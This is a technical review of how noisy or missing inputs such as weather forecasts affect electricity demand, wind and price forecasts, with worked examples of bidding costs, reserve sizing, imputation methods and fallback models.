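Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested how errors in covariates affect demand forecasts. They compared four foundation models with four neural networks trained from scratch, using five years of hourly demand from each of three sources: New England (2015 to 2019), an unnamed North American utility (1987 to 1991) and California (2021 to 2025). They reserved the last year of each for testing and forecast one day ahead.

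In one setting, the models received only past covariates and none for the coming day. In another, they received the true future values. In the rest, Kaljevic and colleagues added random noise to the true values. To set the size of the noise, they fitted ARIMA, a simple statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past, to each covariate and measured the standard deviation of its errors, σ, over six months of later data. At forecast time, they added noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of λ × σ. If σ for temperature were 2 degrees, λ = 0.5 would typically give errors of about 1 degree, and λ = 0 would give a perfect forecast.

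Only three of the eight models, Chronos-2, TimesNet and Informer, can use future covariates. Informer was less accurate than the other two at almost every noise level. The table shows errors in MW for TimesNet and for a version of Chronos-2 that Kaljevic and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on the demand data.

| Data | Model | No future covariates | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | Break-even λ |
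|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | Chronos-2 | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 | 1.8 |
| New England | TimesNet | 567 | 264 | 273 | 301 | 707 | 3.6 |
| Utility | Chronos-2 | 63.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 130.5 | 1.2 |
| Utility | TimesNet | 72.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 122.5 | 2.0 |
| California | Chronos-2 | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 | 0.8 |
| California | TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 | 2.8 |

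The break-even is the noise level at which a model does no better with future covariates than without them. Kaljevic and colleagues do not report it, but it can be estimated by drawing a straight line between their errors at neighbouring noise levels. For Chronos-2 in California, the error is 523 at λ = 0.5 and 590 at λ = 1. The error without future covariates, 567, is two thirds of the way between them, so the break-even is about λ = 0.83.

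For the other two data sets, the break-even lies between λ = 1 and λ = 5, with no measurements in between, so the estimates are rougher. The Chronos-2 estimates hardly depend on the method. Extending the line through the results at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 gives 1.9 instead of 1.8 for New England, and the same 1.2 for the utility. For TimesNet, the true values could be well above those in the table.

The break-even varies because the covariates improve forecasts more in some places than in others. Perfect covariates reduce Chronos-2's error by 51% in New England, 28% at the utility and 16% in California. Where the improvement is smaller, less noise is enough to cancel it. The break-even also depends on fine-tuning. In California, the zero-shot version of Chronos-2 breaks even at a λ of only 0.4.

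TimesNet, a network that detects repeating cycles in the data, loses accuracy more slowly than fine-tuned Chronos-2. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, its error rises by 4% to 14%, compared with 23% to 47% for Chronos-2. TimesNet becomes the more accurate of the two at a λ of about 0.6 in New England and 0.8 in the other two data sets. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that random noise disturbs the main cycles less than it disturbs individual hours, but they did not test this.

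TimesNet's break-even noise levels are high partly because it forecasts poorly without future covariates. A forecaster with noisy inputs could instead use Chronos-2 without future covariates, which has much less error than TimesNet without them. Compared with that option, TimesNet with noisy covariates breaks even at noise levels of about 2.6 in New England, 1.4 at the utility and 0.9 in California. In California, TimesNet, the more robust model, therefore tolerates almost no more noise than Chronos-2 before the covariates stop being worth using.

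λ is hard to interpret because the artificial noise is independent from hour to hour, while real weather errors persist. If 24 hourly temperatures each have an independent error of 2 degrees, the error in the day's average is 2/√24, or about 0.4 degrees. But a forecast that misplaces a cold front can be 2 degrees too warm all day, which shifts demand in the same direction for many hours.

The scale σ also comes from ARIMA's errors, not a weather service's. Kaljevic and colleagues give no value for it in degrees, so readers cannot match a provider's temperature error to a value of λ. In New England, one covariate is the system operator's own day-ahead demand forecast, which Kaljevic and colleagues exempted from the noise procedure. If that forecast stayed accurate while the temperatures became noisy, the break-even of 1.8 is too high for a forecaster whose inputs all get worse together.

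### Real weather forecasts compared with near-perfect ones

Obermeier and colleagues tested how real errors in weather forecasts affect accuracy. The models received archived forecasts that are close to ideal for the period ahead in one version, and the latest ECMWF run issued at least nine hours before the forecast began in the other. The table shows the median error of zero-shot Chronos-2, as root mean squared error divided by the average size of the series.

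| Series | Near-ideal weather | Real weather run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| German solar | 0.227 | 0.264 | 16% |
| German offshore wind | 0.464 | 0.501 | 8% |
| German onshore wind | 0.255 | 0.258 | 1% |
| German demand | 0.025 | 0.025 | none visible |
| Flow on the Baltic Eagle power line | 0.602 | 0.972 | 61% |

Power on the line serving Baltic Eagle, an offshore wind farm, depends on the weather in a small area, so errors there are not offset by errors elsewhere. Across all German onshore turbines, a gust that arrives later than forecast in one region partly offsets one that arrives earlier than forecast in another. The error in the national demand forecast changes too little to show after rounding, which could hide an increase of up to about 4%.

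The past weather data given to a model can matter as much as the accuracy of the weather forecast. For solar power, Obermeier and colleagues replaced the archived forecasts in the model's past inputs with reanalysis data and kept the real forecast for the days ahead. The error of Chronos-2 fell from 0.264 to 0.195, lower than with near-ideal forecasts throughout. The same change made offshore wind forecasts worse.

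A test on one university building gave a similar result for demand. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026), TimesFM 3.0 forecast the building's electricity use on 57 days. The MAE was 19.97 kilowatt-hours with measured weather and 20.14 with archived ECMWF forecasts, an increase of 0.85% that barely exceeds the statistical uncertainty.

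These increases are much smaller than those in the noise experiment, where even the mildest artificial noise (λ = 0.5) raised the demand error of fine-tuned Chronos-2 by 9% to 16%. That noise therefore seems harsher than an ordinary day's weather errors, at least for demand. The comparison is less certain for California, because its covariates include solar and wind output, which are harder to forecast than temperature. If the comparison holds, real covariates are well worth using on a normal day, and the break-even matters mainly when the weather forecast is badly wrong.

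### Why losing an input is worse than never having it

Nearly all the estimates above of the effect of missing data compare a model that uses covariates with the same model set up to run without them. That comparison suits Chronos-2, which accepts any set of covariates and marks missing values to distinguish them from measured zeros. Most machine-learning models need every input they had in training, as Hertel and colleagues explain in the study that withheld inputs. If an input is missing, the program has to substitute a value, and the model applies the same weights to it as it did to the original input.

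A small linear example shows the difference. Suppose a model forecasts a wind farm's output from a weather-based estimate and yesterday's output, with all three scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Output has a correlation of 0.95 with the weather estimate and 0.5 with yesterday's output, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The best linear forecast multiplies the weather estimate by 0.93 and yesterday's output by only 0.03, because the weather estimate already contains almost everything useful in yesterday's output. A model fitted without weather data multiplies yesterday's output by 0.5.

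| Situation | Typical error, in standard deviations of output |
|---|---|
| Weather estimate available | 0.31 |
| Model fitted without weather data | 0.87 |
| Weather model, gap filled with the average | 0.98 |
| Weather model, gap filled with a zero that lies two standard deviations below average | 2.11 |

A study that compares only the top two rows would put the accuracy loss from missing weather data at 0.56. But if the forecaster keeps running the weather model without the weather file, the loss is at least 0.67, and it rises to 1.80 if the software inserts a zero. In the last two rows, the model still has yesterday's output, but its weights were set for days when the weather estimate was available.

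The noise experiment shows the same effect in real demand data. At λ = 5 the covariates contain little useful information, but the models still rely on them. Fine-tuned Chronos-2 then had 1.5 to 2.1 times the error it had without future covariates, and the zero-shot version had up to 2.4 times. Chronos-2 can run without covariates, but it cannot detect that a complete temperature forecast is wrong, so somebody has to withhold the forecast.

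The factor of 2.8 to 3.7 for wind therefore applies to a forecaster who notices that all the covariates are missing and switches to a model that can work without them. A forecaster who does not notice can lose more accuracy. Most faults remove much less data, such as one run from one provider. On EnergyBench's six days with incomplete ICON-EU data, the models that used averages over three weather models lost almost no accuracy.

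## What does a degraded forecast cost a bidder or a grid operator?

A forecast error costs money only if it changes a decision for the worse. Suppose a battery owner's price forecast is €15 per MWh too low in every hour tomorrow. The mean absolute error is €15, but the forecast still identifies the cheapest and most expensive hours correctly, so the battery charges and discharges at the right times and earns its full profit. A wind farm owner who forecasts 15 MWh too little in every hour can lose money. The loss from a volume error depends on how the market settles deviations, and often on whether the forecast was too high or too low.

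### The best bid for a wind farm

A wind farm owner sells tomorrow's expected output in the day-ahead auction and settles the difference with the system operator after delivery. Under two-price settlement, surplus energy earns at most the day-ahead price, and making up a shortage costs at least the day-ahead price. Muñoz, Morales and Pineda (2019), in *Feature-driven Improvement of Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading*, analyse this rule, which Spain and Denmark used at the time. Only one kind of deviation carries a penalty in each hour, and the bidder doesn't know in advance which, so the calculation uses expected prices.

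Take a day-ahead price of €60 per MWh, an expected price of €50 for surplus and €80 for shortage. Selling one more megawatt-hour in the auction gains €10 if the wind farm produces it, because it would otherwise earn only €50. If the farm doesn't produce it, the owner has sold it for €60 and must buy it back for €80, a loss of €20. Let p be the probability that output falls short of the bid. Raising the bid pays as long as 10 × (1 − p) is larger than 20 × p, which holds until p reaches one third. The best bid is therefore the one-third quantile, the level that output will stay below one time in three. In general:

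best quantile = (day-ahead price − surplus price) / (shortage price − surplus price) = (60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1/3

With these prices, the bidder's cost is exactly 30 times the quantile loss at τ = 1/3, so the bid with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest expected cost.

The table applies the formula to an hour with an expected output of 100 MWh and normally distributed errors. The prices and errors are illustrative, although EnergyBench found about a threefold error for wind forecasts without weather data. The cost is the shortfall from the €6,000 the owner would earn on average by always bidding the exact output.

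| Case | Bid (MWh) | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Good weather input, standard deviation 10 MWh | 95.7 | €109 |
| Input missing, bidder adjusts to a standard deviation of 30 | 87.1 | €327 |
| Input missing, bidder doesn't notice and still assumes 10 | 95.7 | €341 |
| Program reads the feed as zero and bids zero | 0 | €1,000 |

Losing the weather input costs a bidder €218 an hour even if the bidder reacts perfectly. Failing to widen the forecast adds only €14, because the bid is less than 9 MWh too high. The false zero is far more expensive, and EnergyBench's program made that kind of mistake with Danish demand forecasts. A false value of 200 MWh would cost even more, €2,000, because the penalty for shortage is higher. At these prices, a bidder should work on keeping the input and rejecting absurd values before refining the width of the forecast.

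That order can change when shortages are very expensive. If the expected shortage price is €500, the best bid is roughly the 2% quantile, which depends heavily on the assumed width of the forecast distribution. The bidder who adjusts loses about €710 an hour, while the one who doesn't notice loses about €2,230, more than a bid of zero would cost.

### What better forecasts earn in trading

Muñoz and colleagues tested how much a better forecast saves, using onshore wind in western Denmark. They corrected the Danish operator's day-ahead forecast with a linear formula that also used the operator's forecasts for offshore wind and for eastern Denmark. This reduced the mean absolute error by 8.5%, from 109.8 to 100.4 MW, but bidding the corrected forecast reduced the cost of deviations by only 1.3% over 874 days. The saving rose to 2.1% when they multiplied the forecast by a factor fitted to the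 penalties of the previous six months.

The saving was small partly because the penalties depend on balancing prices, whose spikes are almost impossible to predict a day ahead. The accumulated saving dropped suddenly during several of these spikes. The test also used forecasts that the Danish operator often uploaded after bidding had closed, but this gave all the strategies the same advantage.

Great Britain uses single-price settlement, in which surplus and shortage trade at the same imbalance price. That price can be above or below the day-ahead price, so a deviation can earn money and the quantile formula doesn't apply. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a live contest run under a simplified version of these rules. From 20 February to 19 May 2024, teams forecast and sold the next day's output of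 a 1.2 GW offshore wind farm and about 2.4 GW of solar panels.

In the contest, each megawatt-hour of a team's own deviation moved its imbalance price by £0.07 against the team. The best bid therefore equals the team's output minus S/0.14, where S is the imbalance price minus the day-ahead price. If the imbalance price will be £7 below the day-ahead price, the best bid is 50 MWh more than the team will produce. Missing the best bid by d megawatt-hours costs 0.07 × d² pounds, which is £700 per half-hour for 100 MWh and £6,300 for 300 MWh.

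A threefold error therefore costs three times as much in the two-price example and nine times as much under the contest's rules. One team's paper, *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025), derives the same quadratic relation for a trader who estimates the price spread correctly, so the team trained a separate power model for trading to minimise squared errors. The £0.07 is an average, and Browell and colleagues note that the real relation is not a straight line. A small wind farm would hardly move the price.

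Better forecasters earned more in the contest. Among teams with reasonably accurate forecasts, a pinball score (quantile loss averaged over nine quantiles) 1 MWh lower was associated with £0.18 million more revenue over the three months (95% interval £0.11 to £0.25 million). The most accurate team scored 22.2 and the tenth most accurate 27.7, a difference worth about £1 million on revenues of nearly £90 million. Bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, £3.2 million more than the winner earned. Knowing the prices too would have raised that to £105.2 million. Three teams gained over £500,000 each by deliberately bidding away from their median forecast, a gain that Browell and colleagues equate to a forecast improvement of more than 10%.

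The team that came second in trading mostly bid its median forecast. It used weather inputs from its own machine-learned weather models, so its errors were less like other forecasters' errors than usual. The British imbalance price depends partly on the wind forecast errors of the whole market, and a bidder who overestimates wind when everyone else does is short when the system is short and power is expensive. Forecast errors caused by an outage at a weather service that most bidders use would therefore probably cost each bidder more than equally large errors caused by one company's failed download.

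### Battery profit as a score for price forecasts

*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares nine variants of foundation models with two specialised price models in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025. In the simulation, a 1 MWh battery buys in one hour and sells in a later hour of the same day, at a cost of €25 per round trip. In one version the trader accepts any price. In the others, limits taken from the quantile forecast cancel the trade if the buying or selling price is too unfavourable. The table shows total profit over the five years for some of the German results.

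| Forecast | MAE (€/MWh) | Profit without price limits | Profit with the strictest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | €131,919 | €80,768 |
| DDNN, a neural network built for electricity prices | 14.58 | €130,434 | €86,123 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | €129,689 | €85,528 |
| Moirai-2 | 21.84 | €121,823 | €72,350 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | €143,474 | n/a |

Moirai-2 had 73% more error than TabPFN-3, but the battery earned only 8% less with Moirai-2's forecasts. Under strict limits, DDNN was the most profitable model in all three countries, and in Spain it earned 18% more than TabPFN-3 despite a larger error.

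The loss from imperfect forecasts also depends on the market. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) replaced perfect price forecasts with a commercial provider's real ones over one month starting 4 May 2024. Day-ahead revenue fell by about 7%, from €41,400 to €38,400, close to the gap in the German five-year results. Revenue from the later intraday auction fell by 34%, from €24,500 to €16,100, although the MAE of the intraday forecasts was only 40% higher than that of the day-ahead forecasts.

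In the German data in *Regime-Aware Conditional Neural Processes with Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (Das and Schlüter, 2025), a 10 kWh battery earned the most in 2022 with the least accurate of three price-forecasting models. That model, a LASSO regression called LEAR, had a mean absolute error of €39.1 per MWh, compared with €31.6 for a neural network. The battery earned an average of €1.13 a day with LEAR and €1.09 with the neural network, out of a possible €1.27. Das and Schlüter suggest that LEAR may have been accurate in the few hours that mattered for trading, but they did not test this.

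Peak detection measures how many hours a forecast is off in placing the day's cheapest and most expensive hours. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, add the two errors together. In the German market, the combined error averaged 5.3 hours for their best model, 6.3 for a LEAR model and 10.5 for a repeat of last week's prices. An error of several hours may not cost much if neighbouring hours have similar prices.

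Hirsch and Ziel also show that scoring forecasts by profit under quantile-based price limits rewards dishonest forecasts. Suppose the trader sets the buying limit at the 90% quantile and the selling limit at the 10% quantile. If the quantiles are honest and the hours are independent, prices meet both limits on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of days. If the forecaster exaggerates the uncertainty so that the limits are really at the 95% and 5% quantiles, the battery trades on about 90% of days. When the extra trades make money on average, the worse forecast earns a higher profit. In the German results above, every model earned more as the limits became looser, so DDNN's lead under strict limits may partly reflect wider forecasts.

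Even without such limits, profit can be a misleading guide to forecast quality. When Hirsch and Ziel optimised a battery to avoid bad days, a LEAR model gave the highest profits at the two most cautious settings, despite having larger errors than their best model. But daily results fell below the LEAR model's stated worst-case level far more often than they should have, so a trader using it was taking more risk than the forecast showed. Anyone choosing between models should consider forecast accuracy, profit and risk together.

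### Reserves and the cost of forecasting too low

System operators hold reserve to cover forecast errors. If the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a reserve of 2.58 standard deviations covers all but 0.5% of hours. An operator whose demand forecast errors have a standard deviation of 500 MW would need about 1,290 MW of reserve, and doubling the standard deviation would double the reserve needed.

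Forecasting demand too high wastes fuel, because too many power stations run. Forecasting it too low can leave the operator short of power, so that it must start expensive fast plants, buy emergency power at prices that often exceed $1,000 per MWh or, in the worst case, cut customers off. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) uses a formula like the wind farm's, in which the best quantile is the cost of forecasting too low divided by the sum of the costs of forecasting too low and too high. If a missing megawatt-hour costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the operator should plan for the 90% quantile. Californian market prices sometimes implied a quantile below one half, which would mean planning for less than the median demand. Hong and Lee conclude that market prices do not include the full cost of a shortage, and let the operator add a premium for reliability.

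They then compared neural networks on Californian demand 24 hours ahead, with weather inputs. For each model they calculated the reserve that would have covered 99.5% of the errors on the low side, as a percentage of the forecast. They trained the models in three ways: on squared error, on quantile loss, and on quantile loss with an added penalty for forecasting too high (bias control). The table's last column, calculated from their figures, adds each model's average bias and reserve to an assumed demand of 25,000 MW.

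| Model and training | Average error | Reserve | Average bias | Forecast plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba, bias control | 3.86% | 12.75% | +508 MW | 28,760 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, bias control | 3.84% | 17.45% | −326 MW | 28,980 MW |
| PowerMamba, squared error | 3.95% | 12.91% | +371 MW | 28,650 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, quantile loss | 3.69% | 14.17% | +355 MW | 28,950 MW |
| PowerMamba, bias control | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW | 29,030 MW |

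The first two models have almost the same average error, but one needs 12.75% reserve and the other 17.45%, a gap of nearly 1,200 MW at this demand. Most of the gap comes from bias: S-Mamba forecast too high on average, so its forecast already included some of the spare capacity. The two models' totals of forecast plus reserve differ by only about 220 MW. The third and fourth models have nearly equal bias, yet the less accurate one needs about 300 MW less. Average error is therefore an unreliable guide to reserves, but the real differences are smaller than the differences in reserve percentage.

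The last row is an extreme case of what Hong and Lee call "fake safety". PowerMamba's forecast was too high in 94% of hours, so its reserve looks very low, but its total capacity is the largest in the table. The bias penalty was meant to prevent this, and it did reduce the average bias of another model, iTransformer, from 1,862 to 456 MW. All these results come from one fixed test period, so the order of the models could easily change in another.

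Consumers who pay a charge for their highest demand face a similar asymmetry. Binder, Schreck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, simulated battery control for such consumers and found that planning with high-quantile forecasts lowered operating costs, even though those forecasts had larger statistical errors.

### Estimating the cost of a missing input

None of these studies removes an input from a forecast and measures the resulting loss in euros or the extra reserve in megawatts. Technical problems delayed weather data during the British contest, but Browell and colleagues do not estimate what the delays cost. Lipiecki and Weron filled gaps in the wind and solar forecasts with zeros, but their profit tables do not separate those days from the others. For now, a bidder or grid operator has to estimate the cost by combining error measurements with the cost rules above.

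If losing the weather data multiplies a wind forecast's error by 2.8 to 3.7, as in EnergyBench, a bidder under two-price settlement can expect the cost of deviations to rise by about the same factor, provided the error distribution keeps its shape and the bidder adjusts the bid. Under the British contest's rules, the cost would rise roughly 8- to 14-fold. The figure of £0.18 million per MWh of pinball score doesn't apply here, because it comes from teams that all scored below 31, and a forecast without weather data would score far higher.

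A battery owner probably loses less. Price errors are 1.2 to 1.5 times as large without covariates, and in the German comparison a 73% larger error came with 8% less profit. But that comparison was between different models over whole years, and a forecaster who loses the wind forecast on a very windy day may miss the cheapest hours.

Hertel and colleagues found that root mean squared error rose 56% when Chronos-2 ran without covariates. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, an operator would need 56% more reserve to cover the same share of hours. In the closest direct measurement, on low-voltage feeders, the 90% prediction interval widened by only 12% without covariates.

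## Should a missing input be filled in, or should another model take over?

When an input is missing at the cut-off, a forecaster can normally either fill the gap with an estimated value and run the usual model (imputation), or switch to a different model that doesn't need that input. Imputation works well for short gaps in measurements, but switching tends to work better when gaps last longer.

### Ways to fill a gap

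The simplest methods fill a gap using other readings from the same series. Last value carried forward repeats the latest reading, and seasonal filling repeats the reading from the same time a day or a week earlier. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap, so it can fill gaps in old records but not one still open at the cut-off. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025) rates all three as adequate for small, isolated gaps.

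Carrying the last value forward is the industry standard in short-term wind forecasting, according to Stratigakos and Andrianesis. In their data from a 100 MW wind plant in New York State, the typical error of the copied value was 3.5% of output after 15 minutes, 9.9% after an hour and 23.8% after four hours. Real gaps often last hours. In *Missing Data in Wind Farm Time Series*, Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie (2020) found an average gap of 3 hours and a longest gap of 29 days in two years of records from 30 European wind farms.

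When a weather forecast is missing, an older forecast run (EnergyBench's fallback) is a much better substitute than a copied value, because it still describes the delivery day.

A program can also estimate the missing value by regression on the inputs that arrived, such as a turbine's output from that of its neighbours. *Data is missing again* (2024) points out that gaps become more of a problem as wind farms grow. If each turbine's reading is missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, a farm with 100 turbines has at least one gap in 63% of its records.

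Some companies use a full forecasting model to fill in missing inputs. The Dutch grid company Alliander uses OpenSTEF, an open-source forecasting package, to estimate measurements that don't arrive in real time, according to LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch. Alliander's grid model needs these values to calculate the load on each cable.

### What a single guess does to the forecast

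Filling in a missing input with a single guess can bias the forecast when output isn't proportional to the input. Suppose a front may or may not reach a wind farm by noon, so the missing wind speed is equally likely to be 6 or 10 metres per second. The farm produces 100 MW at 10 metres per second and, because output rises with the cube of wind speed, about 22 MW at 6. Its expected output is the average of the two, 61 MW. A program that fills the gap with the average speed, 8 metres per second, forecasts 51 MW, which is 10 MW below the expected output.

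The stated uncertainty also becomes too narrow, even in a linear model. The model in the earlier wind example multiplies a weather estimate by 0.93 and yesterday's output by 0.03. Both inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so the best guess for a missing weather estimate is half of yesterday's output. Filling in that guess makes the forecast equal to 0.93 × 0.5 + 0.03, or about 0.5, times yesterday's output.

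That is the same forecast that a model fitted without weather data would make, with the same typical error of 0.87. But the weather model's stated error is still 0.31, because its developers measured it on days when the weather estimate was available. A 90% prediction interval based on 0.31 would contain only about 44% of outcomes.

Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing input with several plausible values, repairs both faults. In the linear example, the true weather estimate varies around the guess with a standard deviation of 0.87. The program draws perhaps 100 values from that distribution, runs the model on each, adds the model's usual random error to each result and pools them. The draws give the forecasts a standard deviation of 0.93 × 0.87 = 0.81. Combining this with the model's usual error of 0.31 gives √(0.81² + 0.31²) = 0.87, the correct total. In the example with the front,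 half the draws are 6 and half are 10, so the pooled forecast averages 61 MW and ranges from about 20 to 100 MW.

The same idea helps when an input has arrived but is uncertain. *Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts* (Reeze, van Es and Schilders, 2026) describes how Alliander replaced the single weather forecast in its OpenSTEF models with quantiles from an ensemble. On real grid equipment, this improved both accuracy and the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. The paper identifies dependencies between weather variables as an unsolved problem. A program that picks wind and sunshine values separately can produce combinations that rarely occur.

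Tawn and colleagues tested multiple imputation on gaps in the records used to fit a model. They took complete data from ten British wind farms, deleted values in patterns copied from 30 real farms, and forecast output 2.5 hours ahead with a linear model. At the highest level of missing data, 11.65% of the values were missing and 99% of the rows had at least one gap. Dropping every incomplete row raised the forecast error by 19%, while filling the gaps with each variable's average raised it by 1.27%. Multiple imputation raised it by 0.72% across all levels of missing data.

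The average did surprisingly well, given that real wind data are not missing at random. Technicians schedule maintenance for calm days, and grid operators often limit a farm's output when it is close to its maximum. Tawn and colleagues added a yes-or-no marker to the model for whether each input was missing, and the marker was statistically significant in 61% of forecasts on average. Drawing several values for each missing input doesn't correct for non-random gaps if the program learned the distribution only from hours when the readings arrived.

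### Generative models and foundation models

Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Missing Values in Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*, stopped treating imputation and forecasting as separate steps. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data resembling its training data, on sets of past output together with the output that followed. The training sets could have gaps. To make a forecast, the program generates many complete sets and resamples them, favouring those that fit the readings that arrived. The outcomes in the chosen sets form the forecast. In mathematical terms, the program averages over everything the missing inputs could have been:

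p(outcome | observed inputs) = ∫ p(outcome, missing inputs | observed inputs) d(missing inputs)

For the test, Wen and colleagues took seven years of hourly data from one American site and deleted 20% of the values at random. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score as a percentage of capacity. This score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

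| Method | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours | 3 hours | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill by regression, then quantile regression | 7.8 | 10.1 | 11.9 | 1 minute |
| Generative model | 7.3 | 9.7 | 11.5 | 7 minutes |
| Fully conditional specification | 6.9 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 41 minutes |
| Quantile regression on complete data | 6.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | n/a |

The generative model recovered roughly half of the accuracy lost to the gaps. An older method from the same group did even better. *Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework* (2022) fits a separate model for each variable given all the others and fills the gaps in each variable in turn, repeatedly. The method also beat quantile regression on complete data, so part of its lead probably comes from a better forecasting model. Its training time grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Wen and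 colleagues estimate more than two hours once neighbouring farms are included.

Deleting values at random produces mostly short gaps with good readings on both sides. In a gap of several hours, the readings on either side contain much less information about the missing values, so the advantage over simple filling could be larger or smaller than in this test.

A foundation model can fill gaps in a series without being trained on it. *Energy forecasting under missing data* (2026), from the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca, compares two ways of preparing incomplete data for the same forecasting network. The data cover electricity use in 100 non-residential buildings and wind generation, degraded in a controlled way to imitate realistic gaps. The first method uses the foundation model Chronos-2 to fill the gaps, then removes physically impossible values in a correction step. The second leaves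 the gaps unfilled and gives the network learned summaries of the series and of descriptive text about it.

| Measure | Gaps filled by Chronos-2 | Gaps left unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, mean symmetric percentage error | 10.14% | 12.11% |
| Buildings, MAE | 8.43 kWh | 10.89 kWh |
| Wind, share of variance explained | 0.870 | 0.794 |

The symmetric percentage error divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value. For wind, the difference in explained variance corresponds to a root mean squared error about 21% lower. Filling brought little benefit for buildings with irregular use and sudden spikes, where a smooth reconstruction misses the spikes. Besides the filling, the two versions differ in that one has the physical correction and the other has the learned summaries. The result therefore supports the complete Chronos-2 method but doesn't show how much of the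 gain comes from filling the gaps.

### Switching to a model that doesn't need the input

Tawn and colleagues also removed inputs at the moment of forecasting. They compared filling the gap by regression on the remaining inputs with refitting the forecasting model without the missing ones, and refitting was consistently better. In ordinary linear regression the two methods give identical forecasts, as in the example above, but Tawn and colleagues used a version that penalises large weights. They suggest that the extra estimation step in filling adds error. Most of the lost accuracy came from missing the latest reading rather than older ones.

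Another advantage of a refitted model that produces quantile forecasts is that its stated uncertainty is already wide enough, because its developers fit the quantiles to data without the missing input.

In *Ten keys to forecast reliability* (2023), N-SIDE, which sells forecasts to grid operators, gives a practical reason to distrust filling in missing inputs. It notes that an input that is easy to guess wouldn't need to be in the model. For critical systems, its forecasts often have two or more backups.

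Tawn's linear models were quick enough to refit whenever an input went missing. A slower model has to be fitted in advance, once for each combination of available inputs. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, so ten inputs require 1,024 models. If each takes a minute to fit, the full set takes 17 hours, or 17 days for EnergyBench's 24 series.

Most of these patterns never occur, because inputs from one supplier usually fail together. Suppose four of the ten inputs come from one weather service, four from another and two from the operator's own meters. Grouping by supplier leaves 2³ = 8 patterns. Before each forecast, the program checks which suppliers have delivered complete, current data and looks up the matching model. If a file is partly filled, the program can try an older run and, if that fails, treat the whole supplier as absent. A model that averages forecasts from several weather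 services needs fewer versions, since it can run on whichever forecasts have arrived.

Grouping too coarsely makes forecasts much less accurate. If a wind forecaster had only two models, one with all the weather data and one with none, the failure of a single weather service would roughly triple the error.

Stratigakos and Andrianesis instead grouped patterns of missing inputs by their effect on accuracy. Their models used the last three readings from eight wind plants, or 24 inputs, which gives 16.8 million possible patterns. An algorithm divided these into ten groups, and they fitted separate model parameters for each group to limit the harm from missing inputs. Carrying the last value forward was slightly better than the grouped models when gaps lasted one 15-minute period, but the grouped models were clearly better when gaps averaged 75 minutes or 2.5 hours.

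### Models that skip a missing measurement

A state-space model can keep running when a measurement is missing, without filling in the value or switching to another model. It keeps a running estimate of a quantity that can't be measured exactly, such as a wind farm's true current output, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. At each time step, a prediction moves the estimate forward in time and increases the uncertainty. An update then pulls the estimate towards the new measurement and reduces the uncertainty. If there is no measurement, the program skips the update.

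Suppose the estimate is 50 MW with a standard deviation of 2 MW, so its variance is 4. Hourly changes in output have a standard deviation of 3 MW, which adds 9 to the variance. After one prediction step, the estimate is still 50 MW and its variance is 13. A meter whose error has a variance of 4 then reads 56 MW. The update gives this reading a weight of 13/(13 + 4) = 0.76, so the estimate rises to 54.6 MW and its variance falls to about 3.

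If no reading arrives for three hours, the estimate stays at 50 MW, as it would if the last value were carried forward. But the variance grows to 13, 22 and then 31, so the standard deviation is 5.6 MW instead of 2. When the meter recovers, the next reading gets a weight of at least 31/(31 + 4) = 0.89 because the old estimate has become uncertain.

Wen and colleagues trace this method to work published in 1980 and note that it has mostly been limited to linear models. It also doesn't help when the missing input is a weather forecast that the model uses as a known input, because the prediction step needs that value.

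### A documented fallback chain

Grid operators need a forecast even when the main model can't run. OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback* describes a fallback chain based on the measured load, with these default settings.

| Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Checks pass | Main model |
| Load has been zero for 24 hours | Zero, or optionally the historical median |
| Less than 50% of load values present | Constant quantiles from the available history |
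| Less than 5% of load values present | None |

When one of its checks fails, OpenSTEF raises an error, and the company using the package has to write the code that runs the next model. The constant quantiles are also crude, since they are the same at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m.

OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback Strategies*, from a different version of the documentation, gives a simple seasonal forecast as the last fallback. This model repeats the load from seven days earlier, or from 14 days earlier if that is missing, and produces no forecast if both are missing. OpenSTEF's *BaseCaseForecaster*, the reference page for this model, adds that the model calculates its uncertainty range from the standard deviation of the repeated values for each hour. Similarly, if the main model's lagged input from seven days earlier is missing, the load from 14 days earlier replaces it.

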